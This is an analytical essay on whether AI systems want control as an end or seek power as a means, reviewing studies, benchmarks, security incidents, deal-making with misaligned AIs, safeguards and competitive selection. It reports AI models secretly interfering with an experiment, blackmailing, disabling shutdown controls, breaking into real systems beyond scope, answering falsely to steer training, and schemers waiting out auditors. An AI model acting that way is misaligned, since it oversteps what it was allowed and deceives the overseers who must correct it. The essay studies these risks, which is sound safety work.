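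The blackmail rates are for models from 2025. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original tests, but they also describe new failures. In one simulation, a team planned to remove a model's ability to object to its own treatment, and the agent running the experiment had already protested. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Ten of the other eleven models interfered only openly or not at all. The agents that interfered took decisions away from people, but apparently for a moral aim, which makes this a case of power as a means.

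### Preferences for power

Another approach is to ask models about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They calculated how highly each model ranked each outcome, and scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI.

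The models' rankings correlated moderately with non-coercive power, and the correlation was no stronger in more capable models. More capable models tended to rank coercive power low, although a few did not.

These preferences could be for power as a means, as an end or both. A model that prefers AI systems to own property may value ownership itself or the things an owner can do. Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues weakens the case for assuming that it values ownership itself. They described 20 situations in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome, for example with a probability of 70 per cent instead of 20. The more capable the model, the more closely its ranking of the starting points reflected the outcomes they were likely to lead to. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, this pattern disappeared. So a model's preference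 for an outcome depends at least partly on its predictions of what will follow, and the same may be true of its preference for power.

A model's stated preferences are somewhat related to its behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models tried to send money to various recipients using a tool that always returned an error. They generally made more attempts for recipients they had said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A stated preference for power could therefore affect a model's behaviour, but it would only roughly indicate how much.

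In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious work, and they preferred abstract, reflective questions to the practical ones people usually ask. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain these preferences. If they are right, models can acquire tastes that nobody intended, which makes an unintended taste for control somewhat more plausible. But the experiment did not measure preferences for power.

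The researchers also gave the models free time with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A control-maximiser would have tried to gain control instead, unless it was hiding its aim or saw nothing worth acquiring. The sessions lasted at most ten turns in an isolated environment, so there may have been little to acquire.

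### When extra access is useless

Tests of agents at work more closely resemble the situations where a drive for control would matter. Yufei He and colleagues used InstrumentalEval, their 2025 benchmark, to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Newer benchmarks give agents more realistic jobs, and power-seeking has been rare in them.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer and looked for actions that gained resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. An AI judge flagged possible cases, and people checked them and confirmed such actions in 40 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.4 per cent. The confirmed rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, partly because it invented instructions for later tasks and started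 on those tasks.

A threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 1 per cent with the threat alone and 2 per cent without it. The threat did prompt Claude Opus 4.6 to go back and fix tasks it had failed, and its output openly stated the aim of staying above the required pass rate. This could reflect a desire to survive, but continuing to run would also have let it finish the remaining tasks.

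Power-seeking was also more common in longer tasks, occurring in 8.7 per cent of those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. An agent that wants power as a means might well behave this way, trying for more access once ordinary methods have failed, although Gemini's invented instructions may account for some of the increase. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks in which extra power could be an advantage, so their results can't show whether a model would want power when it was useless.

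*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does include such a comparison. The benchmark tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's computing budget, using a higher-priority account or disabling shutdown controls. The researchers varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether the shortcut helped with the task and whether the official procedure worked.

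The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the rules prohibited the shortcut but the official procedure worked, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs, compared with 37 when the official procedure was blocked. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

The most useful comparison is between two conditions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. The reported differences imply that the models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it did not. This fits the argument that power is a means, because a model with a strong control drive should have tended to use permitted access even when the task did not need it.

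The comparison can't rule out a weaker or narrower drive. Some shortcuts didn't give the agent more control, and any control it gained might have been worth little to a model that expected the job to end in a few minutes. The researchers were testing whether usefulness to the task matters, so they had no need to make access last when it didn't help with the task.

### The 2026 security incidents

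Evidence from outside planned experiments also points towards power as a means. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

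Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no goals beyond the tasks, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide what they had done. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 is almost a textbook case of instrumental goals. The model's plan to solve an exercise required an email address, and registering one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It didn't need to value money to look for it. The incident also shows that a goal can lead to harmful power-seeking without being large or long-term, since the model only had to solve one exercise.

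Mythos 5 kept claiming that the internet it had reached was a simulation, even though separate copies judged 79 per cent of the same evidence to be real when they saw it piece by piece. This biased reasoning resembles the motivated reasoning that Alexander Turner expects from an AI with a control drive, but it seems to have served the task rather than such a drive.

Something like habit may also have played a part. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gave it momentum to continue. A desire for control doesn't explain this difference very well, because such a desire should not depend so much on when the reminder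 arrived.

The incidents support the idea of power as a means more strongly than they count against a control drive. If Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, it may have seen no lasting control to gain. Otherwise, its written reasoning is a poor guide to its motives, and Anthropic found weak signs inside the network that its reasoning and motives sometimes differed. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

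### The test that is missing

In these studies, models have mostly taken extra power when it helped them finish a task, and rarely otherwise. That supports the argument from power as a means, at least on a small scale. However, the results on reward-seeking suggest that a model may be trying to finish the task only to please its grader. The evidence for control as an end is thin, and consists mainly of cases where models resorted to blackmail even though their replacements would have shared their goals.

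None of these studies measured what a model would give up to keep lasting access that it knew would not help it achieve anything else. Nor did any compare models whose training had made access useful with models whose training had not.

Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused its instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed them. When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that the correct answer would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong answer 74 per cent of the time. When it was told that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, the figure fell to 3 per cent. The transcripts and the correct answers were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have made the difference.

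A test for a control drive could hold the action fixed in the same way. Suppose an agent finishes a job and must either return an administrator account or pay a small part of the project's budget to keep it. The testers tell the agent in half the runs that the account will keep working, and in the other half that it will expire that night. They always add that another agent, with the same goals and its own account, will do all the later work. An agent that wanted access only as a means should return the account in both cases. An agent with a control drive should keep the account more often when told it will keep working.

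The testers would also need to compare copies of the model that were trained differently. Suppose a copy that had learned that access was useful gave something up to keep the working account in 5 per cent of runs, and a copy that had not learned this did so in 0.5 per cent. About 200 runs of each copy would then give the testers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

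## How much danger a control drive adds

A control drive may not make an AI system more dangerous if the system would have sought power anyway as a means to its other goals. The danger the drive adds therefore depends largely on how many systems have it but would otherwise have had little interest in power.

Suppose training could produce 100 different agents. Of these, 30 would seek power as a means, 20 would have a control drive, and 15 would be in both groups. The drive then adds 5 power-seeking agents, not 20, because the other 15 would have sought power without it. These numbers are illustrative, and other assumptions give very different answers.

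| Assumption | Seek power as a means | Have a control drive | Both | Agents the drive adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| The two motives are unrelated | 30 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Most agents are ambitious planners | 90 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Most agents have small or short-term goals | 5 | 20 | 3 | 17 |

The overlap is also large if the same training produces both motives. For example, training an AI to run a business for years might give it both long-term goals and a desire to accumulate resources. The overlap is small if companies mostly train AI systems on short tasks that still reward getting access.

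A count of agents leaves out how dangerous each one is. Suppose an agent that seeks power only as a means has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, an agent with only a control drive has a 4 per cent chance, and an agent with both motives has a 14 per cent chance. In the first example, we should expect 3 disasters if none of the agents had the drive and 3.8 if 20 of them did. The 15 agents that were already seeking power account for 0.6 of the extra 0.8. So most of the harm from a control drive might come from making already dangerous agents slightly more dangerous.

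### Why it might add almost nothing

If Gwern Branwen is right that a desire for power as an end makes no practical difference, the overlap is nearly complete. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with open-ended preferences would want to share the future with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because sharing would leave it with fewer resources. It would also prefer plans in which other agents make few important decisions, because such plans are more reliable. Even AIs that had agreed to divide the universe among themselves would not want to divide it further with newcomers.

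On this view, an agent that seeks power as a means already wants nearly everything a control-maximiser wants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, and only one of them has to be open-ended for this to hold. If it had 100 preferences, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was.

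This argument is strong for superintelligent planners whose open-ended preferences have some influence on what they do. It is weaker for systems that don't plan far ahead, or whose stronger preferences limit how far they act on the open-ended ones.

### Why it might add something

The drive makes the most difference to agents whose other goals are modest or short-term. Those goals give an agent little reason to seek power, but a control drive can persist after the agent finishes its task.

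Small tasks and firm deadlines are also among the simplest ways to make an AI safer. If developers used them so that 5 agents rather than 30 sought power as a means, most of the remaining danger could come from control drives. Control drives might therefore matter more as other precautions improve.

A control drive could also corrupt a well-meaning agent through the kind of motivated reasoning that Alexander Turner describes. An AI that manages a hospital's appointments might take over its purchasing and then its hiring, sincerely believing that each step helps patients. An agent that wanted power only to help patients might do the same, but it would give up control of hiring if evidence showed that patients were no better off. An agent with a control drive would be slower to accept that evidence.

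Turner adds that whoever reviews the AI's actions may also be attracted to power, and so might find the AI's excuses convincing. An AI that checked its own work would have the same problem if it couldn't recognise its reasoning as biased.

### Can people pay an agent that wants control?

Even an AI with unwanted goals might cooperate if it got something in return. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that without such arrangements, people and advanced AI systems will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Companies own their AI systems and have reason to shut down or retrain any that turn out to have the wrong goals. The systems therefore have reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act first.

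Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But people could, for instance, offer computing power in exchange for a cure for cancer, and both sides would gain. With enough bargains like this, continued trade would be worth more to each side than victory. A simple right not to be shut down would do much less, because AI systems would gain roughly as much as people would lose, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it forever.

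Some goals take very little to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to assign it a high score. Developers can give it that score as long as they don't catch it undermining them. The post describes other preferences as hard to satisfy, such as a desire to influence the AI systems a company actually uses, or a desire for reward as a route to long-term power.

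Control is problematic to offer an agent in a trade because the agent can use it to get more. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* classifies payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. AIs with short-term desires may accept payments that bring little influence, but ambitious AIs want influence and the freedom to use it. Payments that offer both are also the most likely to help an AI take over.

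An AI that literally maximised control might accept a harmless reward, such as computer memory. But if it valued every extra bit equally, it could prefer even a small chance of taking over the world and filling it with memory to any warehouse of memory people were willing to build.

### What determines the price

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates what people would have to offer an AI to dissuade it from trying to take over the universe, if the attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success and failure would leave it with nothing. If the AI valued every unit of resources equally and trusted people completely, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. If it thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that they would keep their word, they would have to offer 98 per cent.

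The price is much lower if extra resources quickly become less valuable to the AI. Forethought uses the formula

value of *w* dollars = 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>

The value can never exceed 1, and $394 provides 0.98. A 51 per cent chance of $394 is therefore worth slightly more to this AI than a 50 per cent chance of the universe. If the AI discounts future income by 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough.

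How much it takes to satisfy an agent depends on how quickly its desire levels off, whatever the desire is for. If a control-maximiser measures control in bits, its desire doesn't level off, because each new device it can operate and monitor independently adds about as many bits as the last. A paperclip maximiser is hard to satisfy for the same reason. But a learned control drive need not follow the empowerment formula. An AI might be content with administrator access to the computers it works on and care little about controlling anything else.

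How much an AI must be offered to accept a deal also depends on what it could achieve without one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that are too weak to take over and expect more capable successors to replace them. Such an AI might hope that a successor with the same goals will take over. This hope makes sense for an AI that wants more paperclips to exist, but not for one that wants control for itself, because the successor would have the control instead.

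Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a control-maximiser each have a 1 per cent chance of taking over. The paperclip maximiser also sees a separate 10 per cent chance that a later AI will take over and make paperclips. People promise each AI a share of the future's resources if it helps prevent any takeover, and each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will keep their promise. If both AIs value resources in proportion to their quantity, the paperclip maximiser should accept only a share above 22 per cent, but the control-maximiser, which wants control for itself, should accept anything over 2 per cent. The control-maximiser will therefore accept much less at this stage, but this advantage disappears if it becomes powerful enough to have a good chance of taking over without help.

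The form of payment could still be a problem. Redwood Research suggests donating the AI's payment to a foundation, whose trustees would let the AI spend it on anything harmless. The trustees' veto would barely hinder a paperclip maximiser, since they would probably approve a paperclip factory. But an agent that wanted control for its own sake would lose some of what it wanted whenever it had to ask permission.

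Satisfying an AI's other desires can also make a control drive more influential. In an example from the post on cheaply satisfied preferences, 90 per cent of an AI's motives are easy to satisfy and 10 per cent are ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, the ambitious ones largely determine what the AI does next, although it could still lose what developers give it if they catch it misbehaving. Giving an AI all the high scores it wants might therefore leave its control drive to determine most of what it does.

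### Absolute and relative control

An agent might want absolute control, meaning the ability to sense and do as much as possible, or relative control, meaning more control than other agents have. Empowerment is an absolute measure, because its formula refers only to the agent's own actions and sensors.

Suppose an AI has 10 units of control and people have 100, and a trade would give the AI 5 more units and people 60 more. An AI that wanted more control in absolute terms would accept, because it would have 15 units instead of 10. An AI that wanted more control relative to people would refuse, because its share of the total would fall from 9.1 to 8.6 per cent.

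The AI that cares about relative control would accept only trades that increased its share. Suppose each trade increases people's control by 10 per cent and the AI's by 20 per cent. After 27 trades, people have 13 times as much control as at the start, but the AI has more than they do. Peaceful trade can therefore gradually disempower people if they look only at their own gains. The same could happen with an AI that wanted absolute control, but that AI would also accept trades that left people in charge.

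Wanting absolute control doesn't guarantee peace either, because agents can interfere with one another. In the simulations in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that tried to increase its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts, although its goal did not include the bystander. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52 per cent of those layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. This reduced the user's reward.

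Whether power is scarce also depends on what everyone wants. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extended Turner and colleagues' measure to multiple agents. According to *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, this work proved that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always a loss for the others. A partial result suggested that it isn't scarce when all players receive the same payoff. An agent that wants the largest share of control is in a constant-sum game by definition, but one that cares about its absolute amount of control is not, at least while there are unclaimed resources.

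An unlimited desire for absolute control would eventually produce the same conflict, because resources would run out. Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) starts from a world with one united group of humans and one united group of AIs. If each group values every unit of resources equally, however long it has to wait for it, neither can gain from trade.

Finnveden discusses two ways a deal could become possible. The AIs might care less about gaining more once they had a certain amount, or they might not be united. Control-maximisers could easily be divided because each wants control for itself, whereas paperclip maximisers all want the same thing. People might therefore be able to reward one control-maximiser for reporting on another.

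Some disputes are harder to settle because the two sides can't divide what they want. An AI that wanted half the world's computers could settle for a quarter, but one that wanted the final say over everything could not share it. A desire to be the most powerful agent in the world is therefore the worst case for bargaining. The argument that power is useful as a means doesn't show that training would produce this desire, because extra access usually helps with a task whether or not somebody else has more. Training in which AI systems compete against each other would be more likely to produce a desire to be the most powerful.

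People might also have to share power with an AI that they couldn't remove. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many back-up copies that destroying them all would require an extreme step, such as shutting down the internet. People might still be able to confine this AI to a limited domain. But he points out that an AI with long-term goals would probably keep trying to gain power, and would have opportunities to do so because it was still there. An AI whose control drive was limited to that domain might respect the arrangement, whereas a control-maximiser would treat it as temporary.

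### Why a control drive may be less dangerous

A patient planner may show no sign of wanting power until it has a good chance of success. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imagined AI that would love to dominate the future and has found several security holes in its data centre. Most of the time it does what people ask, and it never uses the holes to seize control because none offers a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught.

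An AI with a crude control drive might be less patient than the planner, which would leave auditors much less to find. Suppose the AI with the crude drive takes access it doesn't need in 2 per cent of its tasks, and auditors have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each case. After 1,000 tasks there would be about 20 cases, and the auditors would have an 88 per cent chance of noticing at least one.

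This advantage depends on how developers react. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses a scenario in which developers repeatedly catch an AI misbehaving and train it not to. Each round of training makes the AI better at avoiding detection, until it is powerful enough to take over. Developers who found an AI hoarding computing power could easily make the same mistake. They would do better to find out which training tasks had rewarded hoarding.

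Crude drives may also stay tied to the situations in which they formed. A single AI that only hoarded spare computers would waste money but pose little danger. The danger would be greater if 100,000 copies each kept an account it didn't need, since thieves or a more ambitious AI could take over those accounts.

An agent's other values may outweigh a weak drive for control, but not necessarily when there is much more control to gain. Suppose an AI values each unit of control at 0.01 points, and would lose 5 points' worth of other things it values by disobeying its user. It would not disobey to gain 100 units of control, worth 1 point, but it would disobey to gain 1,000 units, worth 10. A drive that looked harmless in an office could therefore become dangerous if the AI gained access to something much more powerful, unless the value it placed on control levelled off as it gained more.

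### Which safeguards work on which motive

Forethought proposes training AI systems so that their desire for resources levels off. It accepts that this desire may be hard to prevent, partly because so many training tasks require resources. Developers could reward an AI for preferring a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of an enormous one. This would help with both motives, because an AI that wanted resources only as a means would also become cheaper to pay.

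Developers would have to avoid overdoing this training, because an AI whose desire for money levelled off too soon might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. With control, the same mistake could replace a drive for world domination with a habit of stealing passwords. That would be a great improvement, but companies would still have to deal with the thefts.

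In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train this kind of caution into four open models. They wrote descriptions of an agent for whom additional money, computing power and other assets quickly become less valuable, then trained the models to behave as if they always had such a description in front of them. The training used open-ended situations and excluded the multiple-choice gambles that made up the main test.

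All four models became more cautious, but the two Gemma models learned the trait much more fully than the two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly from money to hours of computing time, which is encouraging because computing time is closer than money to the kind of control an AI might want. However, the larger Gemma model became too cautious on some tests, and all four models became more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards. Short-sightedness might weaken an AI's reasons to seek power as a means, but it could also make a promise of later payment less attractive.

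Without such training, today's models may not be cautious enough. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four leading models became more averse to risk as the stakes rose. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up roughly 15 per cent of a gamble's average payout to avoid the risk. At that rate, they would value an even chance of $20 million at about $8.5 million. Forethought describes an AI that is much less cautious than its main example and would need $3.94 million to cooperate, but even that AI would value the same gamble at only about $0.7 million. Dhoot and colleagues also tested their models on gambles with astronomical stakes, and Forethought reports experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over to such gambles substantially but imperfectly. But these gambles were hypothetical, so nobody can be sure that the caution would last if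 an AI had a real opportunity to take over.

Turner's idea of basing the training reward partly on activity inside the network targets the control drive more directly. The aim is to strengthen the desire to gain power temporarily for the task without strengthening the desire to keep it.

To do this, developers would first need examples in which they knew the AI's motive. They might create these examples by training some copies of a model to value access they have no use for and others to give it up. They could then look for a difference in internal activity between the two groups, check that it also appeared in other tasks, and reward the activity associated with the better motive.

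Turner did not explain how to carry out the proposal, and it could fail in at least two ways. The difference might be specific to the copies that developers had trained, or the network might learn to produce the approved activity while still wanting control. The method would also do little about an AI that wanted power as a means to a harmful goal, unless developers could also identify that goal. But if it worked, it could remove a control drive without making the AI worse at gaining access when its user needed it to.

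The safeguards affect the two motives differently.

| Safeguard | Power as a means | Control as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI small tasks with firm deadlines | Removes much of the reason to seek power | Leaves the drive in place |
| Providing all the resources a task needs | Reduces the need to look for more | Helps only if the drive is easy to satisfy |
| Making access expire automatically | Limits what the AI can accumulate | Limits what the AI can accumulate |
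| Training on tasks where extra access is useless or costly | Teaches the AI to seek power only when it helps | Makes the drive less likely to form |
| Improving the AI's other goals | Removes the harmful purpose | May leave the drive alongside the better goals |
| Paying the AI to cooperate | Works if the goal is cheap to satisfy or takeover is unlikely to succeed | Works in similar cases, but the payment may itself be control |
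| Training the AI to value extra resources less and less | Makes small payments more effective | Does the same, but may leave petty hoarding |
| Auditing for small, unnecessary gains | May miss a patient planner | Likely to expose a crude drive |
| Rewarding the right internal activity | Requires knowing what the AI wants power for | Could target the drive directly |

Automatic expiry is the most dependable of these safeguards because it doesn't require developers to know why an AI wants access. It fails if the AI can renew its own access or change the rules, so someone else has to control the system that grants access.

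## Whether competition favours agents that want only control

Even if training rarely gave an AI system a desire for control as an end, competition between systems could make that desire common. Suppose many AI agents want slightly different things, and those that gain the most resources make the most copies of themselves. An agent that wants only control has no other ends to serve, so it can use all its resources to gain more. Over time, its copies should displace agents that devote some of their resources to people, art or paperclips.

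Even a small difference in spending is enough if it lasts. Suppose every agent earns 10 per cent per period on what it owns. Some agents reinvest all of it, while the others spend 1 percentage point on other ends and so grow by 9 per cent.

| Periods | Growth of those that spend nothing, relative to the rest | Their share of all resources, if they start with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 times | 1.1% |
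| 100 | 2.49 times | 2.5% |
| 500 | 96 times | 49% |
| 1,000 | About 9,250 times | 99% |

After 100 periods, the agents that spend nothing have grown about 2.5 times as much as the others but still own very little. They take over only if the same difference persists for hundreds more periods.

### From human evolution to AI

Bostrom explored this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Humour, art and dancing may have helped our ancestors reproduce, partly by showing off qualities that are hard to fake. In a future where minds can copy themselves and prove their abilities more directly, these activities might bring no advantage. Agents that did nothing but profitable work could then crowd out agents that also enjoyed themselves. Bostrom presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. He concluded that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a "singleton", one decision-making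 authority for the whole world, which could change what agents must do to succeed.

Natural selection can occur without genes or reproduction, as long as individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever works for their competitors.

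In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, but less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so it will sometimes do better. Competitors then have a reason to copy it. Careful developers can't solve this problem alone, because their agents may lose out to less scrupulous ones.

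Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish unless people intervene. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. To prevent this, Hendrycks considers designing agents' motives carefully, constraining what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

This is mainly an argument about power as a means. Hendrycks expects successful agents to seek power because it helps them achieve their goals, and in the example of the law, competition removes scruples rather than goals. People will also do much of the selecting at first, and Hendrycks notes that companies and users are more likely to adopt a system that is useful, or merely seems useful. A control-maximiser would therefore have to work as hard for its users as a system that cared about them, and would have an advantage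 only once it could keep what it earned.

### Are instrumental goals the only real ones?

The philosopher Nick Land goes further in "Against Orthogonality", a blog post that Pollack quotes and discusses in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land claims that Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only real purposes. He says that in nature every final goal began as an instrumental goal that grew out of proportion. This resembles the idea that training turns means into ends, but Land applies it to all goals.

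Land also expects minds that value thinking for its own sake to defeat minds that use it only to serve values they already have. According to *Book review*, a review of Land's collected posts, Land regards limiting thought to serving existing values as deliberate stupidity. Land concludes that a superintelligence would examine and outgrow whatever goals people gave it, and that people should welcome this instead of trying to prevent it.

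Pollack finds Land's claim about nature plausible, since love, loyalty and a sense of justice may all have evolved because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But the origin of a desire doesn't determine what the desire is for now, so someone can love an adopted child without mistakenly believing that the child carries their genes.

Human evolution is also poor evidence that selection produces agents that want only what selection rewards. After billions of years of selection for reproduction, people use contraception and spend money on concerts. Land takes this as a sign that intelligent beings escape the goals imposed on them. But it also suggests that a long competition for power could produce agents that want many things other than power, because selection, like training, acts on behaviour and not directly on motives.

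### Saving now and spending later

The main reply to the selection argument is that an agent with other final goals can also reinvest everything, then spend its wealth once the competition is over. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians will be almost exactly as competitive, because they too can expand at nearly the maximum speed.

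Suppose the civilisations start at opposite ends of a row of 1,000 galaxies, the Locusts travel 1 per cent faster, and whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it. The Locusts get about 502 galaxies and the Eudaimonians 498. The small advantage in speed matters little here because it doesn't compound, unlike the difference between 10 and 9 per cent growth.

Paul Christiano made a more general form of this reply in 2019, called the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith explains it in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain resources. Someone who wants to create happiness can do everything a paperclip maximiser does until the very end, and then make happy lives instead of paperclips.

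*Book review* makes a similar point while largely agreeing with Land that agents with very different long-term goals would pursue Omohundro's drives in the short term. A friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both want to build computers, capture more of the sun's energy and send probes to other stars. They might agree on almost everything for a million years and disagree only about what to do with the results.

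An agent with goals other than control can also serve them better by reinvesting first and spending later. In the growth example, an agent that starts with 1 unit and spends 1 per cent of its holdings each period spends 614 units over 100 periods and has 5,529 left, for a total of 6,143. An agent that reinvests everything for 100 periods has 13,781 units to spend at the end. If it doesn't mind waiting, the second agent gets more than twice as much of what it wants, and it keeps up with the control-maximiser until it starts spending.

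This reply defeats the simplest version of the selection argument, because competition favours agents that reinvest, and an agent can reinvest without wanting control as an end. As in the last-step test, agents that want control as an end behave differently from those that don't only when it is time to spend their resources.

### When waiting doesn't work

An agent will delay spending only if it is patient enough. If resources grow by 10 per cent each period, 1 unit saved now becomes 1.1 in the next, so an agent gains nothing from waiting if it values spending next period less than 91 per cent as much as spending now. Competition would remove many impatient agents, but this selects for patience, and the survivors could still want almost anything.

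Some goals also have a deadline. An AI that cares about people alive today can't wait 100 periods to protect them, though an AI that wants paperclips could wait that long to make them. Carlsmith mentions the need to protect frail human bodies as a possible weakness of agents with good values.

The size of this disadvantage depends on whether the cost grows with the agent's wealth. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit and pays a fixed 0.01 units per period to keep people safe. After 100 periods it has 12,403 units, 90 per cent as much as an agent that spent nothing, and it never falls below 90 per cent. An agent that gives people 1 per cent of its holdings every period has only 40 per cent as much by then, and that percentage keeps falling. Competition therefore disadvantages an agent that shares its wealth much more than one that protects people at a fixed cost. But the fixed cost could rise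 if rivals threatened those people to gain an advantage.

Saving makes sense only if the agent can keep what it saves. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, because resources are far apart and an attacker would have to send a great deal to take them. On that view, a patient agent could claim its galaxies, defend them using few resources and eventually use the rest. Another commenter objected that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, in which case an agent would have to use less efficient ones or devote much more to defence.

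If attack is easier than defence, patient agents might go on building up power forever, even though none of them wants power as an end. Any agent that stopped reinvesting would become weaker than its neighbours, who could then take what it had saved. The agents could escape this by agreeing to limit their weapons, since they would all rather use their resources for something else. But they couldn't make such an agreement with an agent that wanted as many weapons as possible.

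Finally, the agent has to keep its original goals while it waits. If in each period there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent, or the successor it builds, comes to value growth for its own sake and never changes back, only 37 per cent of the patient agents would still have their original goals after 100 periods. The others would keep reinvesting after the time came to spend, so competition would not correct the change.

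Careful agents could check each successor before handing over their resources, but the checks take time and money. If checking reduced their growth from 10 to 9 per cent, they would fall behind at the rate in the first table. Carlsmith says that agents that don't mind if their values drift can save the expense of preventing it, and that valuing useful means as ends may be a competitive advantage, so there may be steady pressure towards valuing them that way.

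This is the most serious difficulty for the reply, especially over long periods, because even a tiny risk that agents' goals will change adds up. But its importance depends on how reliably future AI systems can copy their goals, which nobody knows yet. Software, unlike people, can copy itself exactly, but an exact copy gains no new abilities, so the risk arises when an agent redesigns itself to keep up with competitors.

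### What competition would select for

Carlsmith also describes "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy, even if only to turn it into paperclips, would refuse to do this because it would destroy what they were competing for.

A control-maximiser differs somewhat from a locust, since it would burn a galaxy only if that gave it more control later. It might also fill a warehouse with computer memory while a rival used the same materials to build factories and grew faster. And because it wants control for itself, it would hesitate to hand its resources to a more capable successor, so competition would favour an agent that did so without hesitation.

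If selection shapes agents' final goals, the winners are therefore more likely to value growth, or the spread of agents like themselves, than control as the empowerment formula measures it. Like a control-maximiser, they would not want what they gained for any further purpose.

Carlsmith isn't certain that locusts would win. He concedes that he chose them from all possible agents because they make the strategy-stealing assumption fail, and that real competition might never produce them. He also doubts that agents fall on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. A world of locusts might not be entirely bleak, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and that kind of intelligence might come with consciousness.

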